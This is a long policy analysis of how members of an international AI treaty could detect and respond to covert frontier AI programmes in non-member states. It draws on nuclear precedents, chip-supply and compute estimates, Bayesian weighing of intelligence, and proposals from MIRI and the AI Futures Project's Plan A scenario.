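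A closed state's remaining weak point is its purchases abroad, if it still needs foreign chips, memory or machines. Its suppliers, shippers and banks may be in member countries, where governments can demand records. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual payments for AI hardware, as banks already do for suspected money laundering, but note that buyers can hide behind shell companies. These alerts would help most against a state still building up its stock of chips.

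How useful these sources would be depends on which countries join the treaty. Much of the record described here is American, British or Israeli. According to the Wilson Center, West German intelligence estimated in 1974 that Israel had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, did not update that figure until 1981, and in 1985 still had no proof that Israel had nuclear weapons. East Germany's spies relied largely on what they could learn from West German officials. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, members would lose the intelligence service with the best record and would have to monitor the country that knows most about how such services work. If it joined, the other members would have to decide how far to trust American conclusions without seeing the sources behind them.

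## How the problem differs from the nuclear one

Most of the secret programmes that foreign governments have uncovered were nuclear, and draft AI treaties borrow heavily from the nuclear regime. The comparison is misleading because members would probably find AI chips easier to track than uranium, but a non-party's use of the chips after delivery would be harder to detect than almost any stage of a bomb programme.

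### Supply, power and ageing

More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and engineering firms in many more can make parts for the centrifuges that enrich it. Pakistan and North Korea obtained enough of both despite export controls. Advanced chips come from far fewer places. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, and think only two or three plants run the production process behind most AI chips. They expect such a supply chain to be very hard to copy in secret. This greatly improves the odds of detecting a secret effort by any non-party except China or, if it stayed out, the United States.

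Electricity use also makes AI sites easier to detect than nuclear ones, though less consistently. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs about 100 kilowatts, while a site with 40,000 H100s needs about 64 megawatts, hundreds of times as much. The advantage disappears when the comparison is with plutonium production. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which can make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, gives off about 25 megawatts of heat, and few other buildings look like a reactor.

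Nuclear material also lasts much longer than chips. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state that hid some in 1970 still has nearly all of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years. A non-party that hid chips before a treaty began would eventually need more, and each purchase would give members another chance to notice. But the number of chips a programme needs is falling, which makes this less of a help to members.

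### A target that shrinks

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, largely because the physics of a bomb does not change. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 3^t

A task that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. Satellites can find a site of 10,000 H100s if its owner does not hide it, but not one of 1,000, so after two years of progress they would no longer find the programme. The table compares this tripling of efficiency each year with the 50% annual growth that Parshall assumed under a treaty like MIRI's.

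| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if efficiency grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 120 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 14 | 880 |

A non-party would not be bound by any research ban, and would probably fall between the two columns. The historical rate came from a worldwide field that published much of its work and had more computing power every year. One state working alone could hardly match that, unless it was the United States or China.

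Progress can also jump suddenly, which the average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Members might get no warning of another such step. Nuclear inspectors faced something similar when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method that required enormous buildings and tens of times more electricity. But that change took decades, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stayed the same.

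These gains more than offset the ageing of hardware. Suppose a non-party hid 10,000 chips and a tenth of them failed each year. After two years it would have 8,100, but with efficiency tripling annually, those chips could do work that would have required about 73,000 at the start. Developers can also increasingly spread a training run over many sites, so the remaining chips need not be in one conspicuous building.

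### No explosion, and an ordinary purpose

Sensors abroad detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, so treaty members learned the dates without informants. No such sensor can detect a developer testing a new AI model, because the developer does this by setting the model tasks on the computers that trained it. Even for nuclear weapons, detecting tests does not reveal every program, since Israel has built its arsenal without a confirmed test.

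Reactors and enrichment plants have civilian uses too, but there are few of them. About 30 countries have nuclear power, with a little over 400 reactors among them, all at known locations. To make a weapon from its reactor fuel, a state would also need a plant to extract plutonium or enrich uranium further, and months to do the work, whereas the owner of an AI data centre would only need to change the software to repurpose it.

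The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare a missile silo, which is easy to recognise and has one purpose, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, places AI clusters between the two, because they are large industrial sites but can serve companies, researchers, spies and armed forces at once. In a state outside the treaty, a cluster seems closer to the fermenter. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors with access to a building could fit slow cables. Members watching a non-party's building from outside could neither see the cables nor change them.

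### A finished model can be copied

An inventory should reveal a theft of plutonium because material will be missing, but someone who steals a model's weights copies a file and leaves the original in place. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A stolen model is also more useful to the recipient than stolen nuclear designs were. A. Q. Khan's customers received centrifuge plans and parts but still had years of building ahead. A non-party that acquired a model would have the finished product and could skip the training run that members were watching for. It would still need chips to use the model, and a great many to run thousands of copies. Counting hardware would therefore remain worthwhile, but members could never establish that a state lacked a particular model.

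Copying also makes late detection much less useful. Daley points out that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Members who found a secret reactor in its fifth year might still stop it before it produced much plutonium. If they found a data centre a week after its training run ended, closing it would not remove the model.

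Many models are available without theft. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of models whose weights anyone can download with the scores of the best models that companies sell but do not publish. On 3 December 2026, the strongest downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a commercial model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months by its own method and about four months by Epoch AI's.

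Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer. Still, a non-party with no AI industry can start within about half a year of the best public models by downloading one. It would not need much hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, so at one byte each a copy would fit in the memory of 14 H100s, just under the 16 that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored even in a member state.

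A treaty would stop members' companies from publishing stronger models, but nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. Non-parties would start from the best model published before the treaty took effect, so each release until then gives them a stronger starting point. If China stayed out, its companies could go on publishing, and every other non-party would benefit.

### The outsider may be ahead

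When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all members. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992, and the treaty survived. But its leading members always knew at least as much about bombs as any outsider did. They could look at a building or a shipment and judge what it was for, because they had built the same things.

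AI treaty members might not have that advantage. If the United States stayed out, it would have most of the chips, many of the best researchers, and models that members had never seen. Members that had stopped their own frontier research would also fall further behind each year in understanding what they observed. An estimate such as "40,000 H100s for two years" depends on current methods, and members would not know how far the outsider's methods had improved. If the outsider were a Gulf state or another chip importer, members would know more at first, but a long halt would slowly erode that lead too.

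### A small profession that can work anywhere

Nuclear weapons programmes need specialists who work with rare materials in a few guarded places. AI researchers mostly work for private companies, change employers often and can do their jobs anywhere with a connection to enough chips. But the profession is small, so Scher and colleagues think states might be able to keep track of its members.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff. The published contributor lists for six well-known models add up to 2,708 names, and the estimate roughly doubles that because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough to be counted. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million know the technical basics.

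A secret project would be easier or harder to notice depending on which of these groups it recruits from. The table assumes a team of 300, about the number of contributors named in the GPT-4 technical report.

| Group | Approximate size | Share taken by a team of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | most of the group |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 6% |
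| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 0.4% |
| People with basic technical knowledge | millions to tens of millions | almost none |

If 300 people left the leading companies for one small country, the move would be widely discussed among their colleagues. But a government could hire 300 conference attendees who already lived in its country, and hardly anyone abroad would notice. That team would be weaker than one from the leading companies, but perhaps not by enough to reassure treaty members. The papers for three strong Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, each list fewer than 200 contributors.

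Scher and colleagues would verify a research ban partly by tracking where scientists work and placing auditors in the riskiest organisations, which only a cooperative government would allow. Among scientists in a state outside the treaty, members would know most about those who had emigrated from member states. Member states might be home to most of the world's leading researchers if the United States and China both joined.

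The treaty could also increase the supply of recruits, since it would end the work of several thousand highly paid specialists. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that other states could not hire them. Paying AI researchers to stay in their own countries would probably cost less than finding them after they had left.

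### How few chips the ideas need

Monitoring chips would reveal little about research if researchers hardly needed chips. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett then used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how much hardware and how many operations its experiments had required.

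About half of the innovations could have been made with eight H100s or fewer. By MIRI's own reading of the data, the share rises to about two-thirds at 16 H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft. The inventors of the transformer trained each model on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. All the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in little more than a day.

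Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a large model among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow such research dramatically, and that American chip controls probably have not done so in rival countries.

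The usual reply is that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone still has to prove it at scale. Barnett accepts much of this. The study counts the experiments in the original papers, so it omits failed attempts and often the later work showing that an idea works in a larger model. It also covers only the main phase of training and only methods that companies disclosed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, similarly notes that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments to check their ideas.

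The hardware used in such research has also been growing, by a factor of about 2.1 a year in Barnett's data. If that trend continues, the typical innovation would use around 1,000 H100s by 2028. Researchers might manage with fewer chips, since the study records how many they used when chips were plentiful rather than the minimum they needed.

The need for large tests would help inspectors considerably among treaty members. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, so they would notice a new technique when someone tried it on a larger model. A non-party would submit no code, so members would have to find the test from outside, and even the 1,000 H100s projected for 2028 are too few for satellites to pick out. The need for large tests would therefore hold back a small state that was short of chips, without making its research much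 easier to see. It would hardly slow China, which could run such tests on a tiny fraction of its commercial hardware.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the work that would otherwise require more people, and people are the most likely source of a leak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days from AI agents for every human working day. Before June, the agents had contributed fewer working days than people. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

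The ratio gives only a rough sense of what could change, because a day of an agent's work is not equivalent to a day of a person's. If it were, 73 people with agents would do as much as 300 without them. If each person had a 1% chance per year of revealing the programme, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would fall from 95% to 52%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would fall from 26% to 7%.

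The agents still depend heavily on people. OpenAI says its staff set the priorities and choose which results to pursue, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Their performance is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

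In September, Anthropic published measurements of its model Claude's role in the company's AI research and development. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, though none of it ran without people. Claude models made these ratings themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the increase is hard to doubt.

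An outside assessment of Anthropic suggests that a foreign government could measure little of this. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company with its cooperation, saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. It writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Treaty members watching a non-party would have no interviews or internal data, and they would be trying to answer a harder question.

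Automation also changes which data centres matter. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking for new training was much easier than checking what existing models were used for. They could set the harder task aside because models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. The 2026 figures make that harder to assume. If agents can do useful research, a non-party's ordinary data centre could contribute to a forbidden programme without training anything, by running a model that someone else had published.

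A state that replaced researchers with agents would have fewer people who might talk, but it would need to acquire more chips. OpenAI calls computing a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. This need for chips partly offsets members' loss of human sources, because members are better at tracking hardware than anything else, at least while a state is still buying it.

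### When better verification backfires

Better monitoring technology may not make verification easier. Daley argues that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. The argument concerns a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let a joint body check them.

To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, the joint body would want to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The same data could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and which sites do military work. A government that feared this would hand over less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Better analysis could remove some of that doubt, but it would also extract more secrets from the data the government provided, including data collected years earlier. Opponents of the agreement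 could then use the remaining doubt to demand more access, which would give the government another reason to withhold data.

Daley takes the political part of the argument from the history of the nuclear test ban. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of it was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret.

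Much of this cycle cannot start with a non-party, because the state never agreed to provide any data. It also hosts no inspectors whom it could obstruct or mislead. Members would not have to limit what they collected to protect the non-party's secrets, and could keep everything their satellites and informants provided. In that narrow respect, a non-party is simpler to monitor than a member.

Other parts of the argument do apply. Better sensors would still lead states to hide their work better, as they did with India before its 1998 tests. A non-party would also be free to use AI to look for gaps in members' surveillance. The dispute over how much doubt to accept would probably be worse than in Daley's case, because there would be more doubt and no agreed procedure for reducing it.

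The cycle could also discourage states from joining. If members responded to their fears by demanding stricter inspections of one another, each new demand would make membership riskier for a government with military or commercial secrets in its data centres. A hesitant state might stay out, and members would then know less about its computing than they would have learned from the weaker inspections it had been willing to accept.

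## Weighing the evidence on one suspected programme

Members would rarely get proof that a non-party was running a secret programme. They would more likely have a few signs, such as chips missing from the import records and a building that might be a data centre, each with a possible innocent explanation. Members can use probability theory to estimate how strongly these signs together support the suspicion.

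### An illustrative case

The following case and its probabilities are imaginary. Members suspect that a non-party is secretly running 20,000 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. If the programme exists, members have a 0.6 chance of finding it with satellites, 0.5 with chip records and 0.4 with informants.

The programme stays hidden only if every method misses it. If the methods work independently, members can multiply the chances of a miss:

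chance that all three miss = (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12

The chance that at least one method finds the programme is therefore 0.88, much higher than with satellites alone. MIRI similarly thinks that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep distributed training secret. But it assumes a treaty whose members cooperate with inspectors.

The 0.88 is the chance of an alarm if there is a programme. Members need to know the chance that there is a programme if they get an alarm, which also depends on two other numbers. One is the prior, the probability they would have given to a programme before looking, which is 10% here. The other is the chance that at least one method raises an alarm when there is no programme, which is 20%. If the three methods are equally prone to error, each gives a false alarm about 7% of the time, so adding methods raises the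 overall chance of a false alarm.

The result is easiest to see by imagining 1,000 states in the same position:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| No programme | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 268 | 732 | 1,000 |

Of the 268 states that set off an alarm, 88 have a programme, so an alarm raises the probability that a state has one from 10% to about 33%. Of the 732 that do not set off an alarm, 12 have a programme, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1.6%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Members who accused a state after every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three, even with a search that finds 88% of programmes.

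It also matters which methods raised the alarm. The table assumes that members know the results of all three, including any that found nothing.

| What raised the alarm | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|
| Informants only | 13% |
| Chip records only | 18% |
| Satellites only | 24% |
| Chip records and informants | 65% |
| Satellites and informants | 74% |
| Satellites and chip records | 81% |
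| All three | 97% |

A single sign makes a programme only a little more likely, because the other two methods would probably have found signs of a real one too. A second sign makes a programme more likely than not. Members with one sign would therefore gain most by checking it with a different method.

### When the methods fail together

The multiplication above assumes that a programme's chance of escaping the satellites has no bearing on its chance of escaping the informants. In practice, a government that disguises its cooling equipment will probably also buy chips through front companies and keep a close watch on its staff. Suppose that half of all secret programmes are careless and half are careful:

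| Type of programme | Satellites | Chip records | Informants | At least one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Each method still succeeds as often on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.88 to 0.75. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a programme exists is 3.4% instead of 1.6%. Almost all the programmes that members miss are careful ones, which probably belong to the governments most determined to finish.

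If half of all programmes are careful, a second search that finds nothing also lowers the probability less, from 3.4% to only 2.2%, because whatever hid a programme from the first search would probably still hide it from the second. If the methods were independent and had a fresh chance of detection in each search, the probability would fall from 1.6% to 0.25%.

Different methods can also share the same error, as they did when American agencies assessed Iraq's weapons programmes. In the illustrative case, an informant's story and a suspicious satellite image together give a 74% probability that the suspected programme exists. But if the analysts saw a data centre in an ambiguous image only because they had heard the story, the image would add no evidence and the probability would be about 25%. Ideally, analysts should judge the image before hearing the informant's story.

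### Starting from more suspicion, or searching more places

Changing the prior makes a large difference:

| Probability before looking | After an alarm | After no alarm | After no alarm, if half of programmes are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 65% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 81% | 13% | 24% |

Two governments could agree about the reliability of every sensor and still disagree about what an alarm meant. A government that initially put the chance that the programme existed at 10% would still think after the alarm that it probably did not, while one that started at 50% would be fairly sure that it did. Better satellites would narrow that gap only slowly. Requiring each government to state its prior and its reasons before the search began would help more.

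A prior can reasonably rest on a state's ambitions, its past conduct and any gap in the chip balance. But members must not count the same evidence twice. If they choose a prior of 30% because chips are missing, they cannot also count the missing chips as an alarm.

The 10% prior is also appropriate only for a state that members already have some reason to suspect. If members monitored 30 non-parties that had no secret programmes, and each had a 20% chance of causing a false alarm in each round, members should expect an average of six false alarms per round.

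Screening buildings is harder still. Suppose one of 1,000 large buildings in a country contains the chips, and members' methods flag 88% of real sites and 20% of innocent ones. They would flag about 200 innocent buildings, and any flagged building would have less than a 0.5% chance of being the right one. Suppose a closer look then confirms 80% of real sites and 2% of innocent ones. About four innocent buildings would remain, and each remaining building would have a 15% chance of being the right one. However, the second stage would also lower the chance of finding the real site from 88% to 70%.

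### How much computing could stay hidden

Published estimates do not rule out a hidden programme of 20,000 chips, even if both the United States and China joined a treaty. A researcher at MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. States might hide chips before the agreement began. They might also buy large numbers of gaming processors and modify them for AI, though the researcher thinks others would easily detect this. The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, but the researcher knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

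The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed analysis in July 2026 as part of a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. Both countries control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

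A supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates with 80% confidence that China, if it began a year before the deal and acted competently, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 75 times the size of the programme in the illustrative case. The estimate does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

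To work out what such a project could achieve, the group imagined a secret data centre beneath a Chinese hydroelectric station. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says they calculated how much power it would need, how smuggled chips would reach it and how fast its AI would then improve. Their central assumption is that a project with a tenth of the computing power for research would take six times as long (80% range: 3.5 to 8) to go through the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI.

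In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship between computing power and the speed of progress holds at that scale, progress that took those companies a year would take the secret project about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22. The team estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

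That 10% is the chance that the project both stays hidden and advances quickly enough, so the chance of escaping detection alone could be higher. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario thinks espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, but gives no calculation. The critic also assumes a stricter treaty, under which the great powers have dismantled their own chip industries and are looking hard for cheats.

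The estimates of hidden computing differ less than they appear. *Plan A* projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, roughly ten times the number at the end of 2025. The last row gives Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling for comparison.

| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | all chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% of the 2025 stock |
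| *Plan A* | what China could divert to one covert project | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% of the 2029 stock |
| Epoch AI | chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.4% to 7.9% of the 2025 stock |

As shares of the world's chips, the MIRI and *Plan A* ranges largely overlap. Much of the difference in absolute numbers comes from the growth that *Plan A* expects before its deal begins. The rest comes from what each estimate counts and its method. The MIRI range is one person's guess, while *Plan A* uses a model. *Plan A* says that many of its authors had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

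Epoch's figures deserve more weight than the two forecasts because they cover smuggling that has already happened. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the 2025 stock, above the top of both forecast ranges. Many smuggled chips probably serve ordinary customers, but both forecasts still depend on governments enforcing the rules much better than they do now.

How much a hidden stock of chips matters also depends on what the treaty allows its members to do. Under *Plan A*, lawful computing keeps growing, so a covert project falls further behind, whereas under a complete halt like MIRI's, nobody else advances. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one author suggests that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under *Plan A* but might bring an advantage after a decade-long halt, if better algorithms had made them 10 to 100 times more productive. The critic replies that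 most chips seem to fail after about five years, and that a state would struggle to exploit a powerful model in a world with few robots and data centres.

Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small hidden project to reach superintelligence within two years should expect today's leading companies, which have far more chips, to do so within months. That is a sound reason to worry about those companies first, but a hidden project would be no easier to find.

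### If the United States or China stays out

Both forecasts assume that the United States and China are members and that the danger is cheating. *Plan A* relies on the two governments ordering their own companies, and factories in countries they influence, to sell only to licensed customers. Other countries join later with little say, because the paper considers it unlikely that any of them could do much with AI alone.

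If a smaller state stayed out of such a deal, members could still trace most of the chips it bought. But the 98.5% figure refers to chips that auditors could then monitor. Members might know exactly where a non-party's chips were without knowing what they were being used for.

If China stayed out, the unmonitored share would be more than 5% rather than 1.5%, counting only the chips its companies openly held at the end of 2025. If the United States stayed out, the estimate would be nearly useless, since American companies own most of the world's chips. Members would also lose intelligence from American satellites and spies. If they had only chip records left in the illustrative case, finding nothing would lower the probability of a programme from 10% to 5.6%, rather than to 1.6%.

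A non-party also has different incentives from a signatory that cheats. *Plan A* argues that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success and so would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. A non-party would get the same benefit without signing or cheating.

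*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* treats the deal's collapse as a greater worry than secret projects. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by 2040 at about 50%. The remaining members would then face a party that still had all its formerly audited data centres, which would be easy to find and far more powerful than anything it could have hidden.

### Whose evidence, and who decides

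Scher and colleagues rely on state intelligence as one way to locate chips. A treaty body would probably have no satellites or spies of its own, so it would depend on the intelligence its members chose to share.

The IAEA has long used intelligence from member states, with mixed results. In February 1993, the United States showed the agency's board satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which helped persuade the board to demand access. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the United States did not give the IAEA its evidence until April 2008, and the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained about the delay. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

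Members may also attach conditions to what they share. Some governments that gave the IAEA documents about suspected Iranian weapons work would not let it pass copies to Iran. Iran called the material forged, and inspectors could not fully test that claim because they could not show Iran the originals. A treaty body would face a similar problem with a non-party, which would have even less reason to respond.

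A government can mislead a treaty body without forging anything, by leaving out searches that found nothing. In the illustrative case, the chance of a programme is 24% if satellites raise an alarm but chip records and informants turn up nothing. If a member reported only the alarm, the body would calculate 48%. The body should therefore ask members to report unsuccessful searches too. It could also buy its own commercial satellite images, and ask several intelligence services for their conclusions before they discuss the case with each other.

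Even when the evidence is genuine, somebody has to decide what it means. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario *Plan A* for having no agreed way to do this. In the scenario, a dispute over a risky training method reaches the American and Chinese presidents, who bargain and threaten until they compromise. The essay argues that agreements normally exist to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. It also suggests that any rule acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

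A follow-up comment on the essay, by the same author, makes a comparison with nuclear deterrence that is more worrying for treaty members watching a non-party. The United States and Russia both have radar that would detect a missile launch, and each knows the other has it. AI has no equally clear alarm, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree.

Members could at least split the decision in two. A technical panel could estimate the probability that a programme exists and publish its prior and its assumptions about false alarms. A political council could then decide whether that probability was high enough to act on. Governments would still argue about the prior, but everyone could see how much the estimate depended on it.

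### A supervised project to imitate the hidden one

Members would also want to know what 20,000 hidden chips could achieve, which would be hard to judge if they had stopped their own frontier research. The MIRI researcher describes how international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a covert project has. Its progress would roughly indicate how far the hidden project might have got.

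The objection is that the authorities would be doing the research the treaty exists to prevent. The researcher says the idea sometimes sounds like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like hiring hackers to test a company's security. The researcher points out that if international supervision could make such work safe, the world would probably not need a halt. But knowing nothing about a rival's progress also sounds bad, especially if the treaty lasts for decades. The researcher takes no firm position and leaves the question to negotiators.

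Theft is another danger. A non-party that stole the shadow project's model or methods could skip years of its own work and so increase the threat the project was meant to measure.

The authorities would also have to decide how many chips to give the shadow project. The MIRI researcher's range runs from 10,000 to 500,000. By the *Plan A* rule that a tenth of the computing power makes progress six times slower, a project at the top of that range would advance about 20 times as fast as one at the bottom. The authorities could choose a size only after estimating how many chips the non-party had hidden, and the shadow project could not provide that estimate.

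## What members can do about a state outside, and what proof each step needs

Members need stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if their suspicion were wrong. Refusing to sell chips to a state would do limited harm, while bombing its data centre could start a war.

### Matching the evidence to the step

A simple rule shows how the stakes affect the standard of proof. A step is worth taking if

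probability of a programme > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

How sure members should be before taking a step depends on how much harm it would do if the state is innocent and how much benefit it would bring if the state is guilty. If the benefit is nine times the harm, members should act once the probability of guilt passes 10%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, they should wait for 90%. In the imaginary case of 20,000 hidden H100s, the probability was at most 24% with one sign, 65% to 81% with two, and 97% with three.

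Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will think the gain from striking a guilty state is extremely large. If it is 99 times the loss from striking an innocent one, members should strike when the probability of guilt is at least 1%. But a search that found nothing still left a probability of 1.6%, so members who followed this rule would attack about 60 innocent states for every guilty one. The true gain is smaller, because a strike might fail, the programme might never have succeeded, and members could often look again first. Even so, two governments with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions about using force because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

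Sanctions apply to a whole state, so members need to know only that it has a frontier AI programme. To sabotage or bomb a data centre, they also need to know which building it is and what its chips are doing.

Members also need the first evidence early, because they would have to confirm it and try milder measures before using force. Suppose a training run takes two years, and members spend six months confirming their suspicion, nine months on sanctions and three months preparing a strike. They would need the first credible sign by month six, and most past weapons programmes stayed hidden for longer than six months.

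No treaty text sets out standards in this detail, but the following would be reasonable.

| Step | What members must establish | Standard of proof | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering supervised computing | nothing | none | before the state builds its own |
| Refusing chips and cloud services | that the state has not joined | none | before the chips arrive |
| Broad sanctions | that a forbidden programme exists | more likely than not, from two independent methods | many months before training ends |
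| Cyber sabotage | which computers the programme uses | strong evidence about the site and its use | before training ends |
| Destroying hardware | the building, its contents, and that nothing milder would work in time | near certainty, from several independent methods | before anyone copies the finished model |

### What MIRI's treaty would do about outsiders

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect forbidden programmes in countries outside the treaty, and disrupt them if necessary. This is its reply to the usual objection to a halt, that those countries would carry on.

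Members would start by offering inducements to join. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, since the expense might otherwise deter smaller countries from joining. Supervised computing would also help verification, because inspectors could see the work that countries did on it. The offer would appeal least to a government that wanted frontier models, which no member could train.

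Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would refuse almost all sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. MIRI would add import bans on AI services from these states, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with outsiders.

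The treaty would bar members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest even if they move to a state outside the treaty to do such work. A court could try these cases on evidence about one person, without deciding whether a state had a secret programme. But members could arrest someone only if that person left the host state or the host state cooperated.

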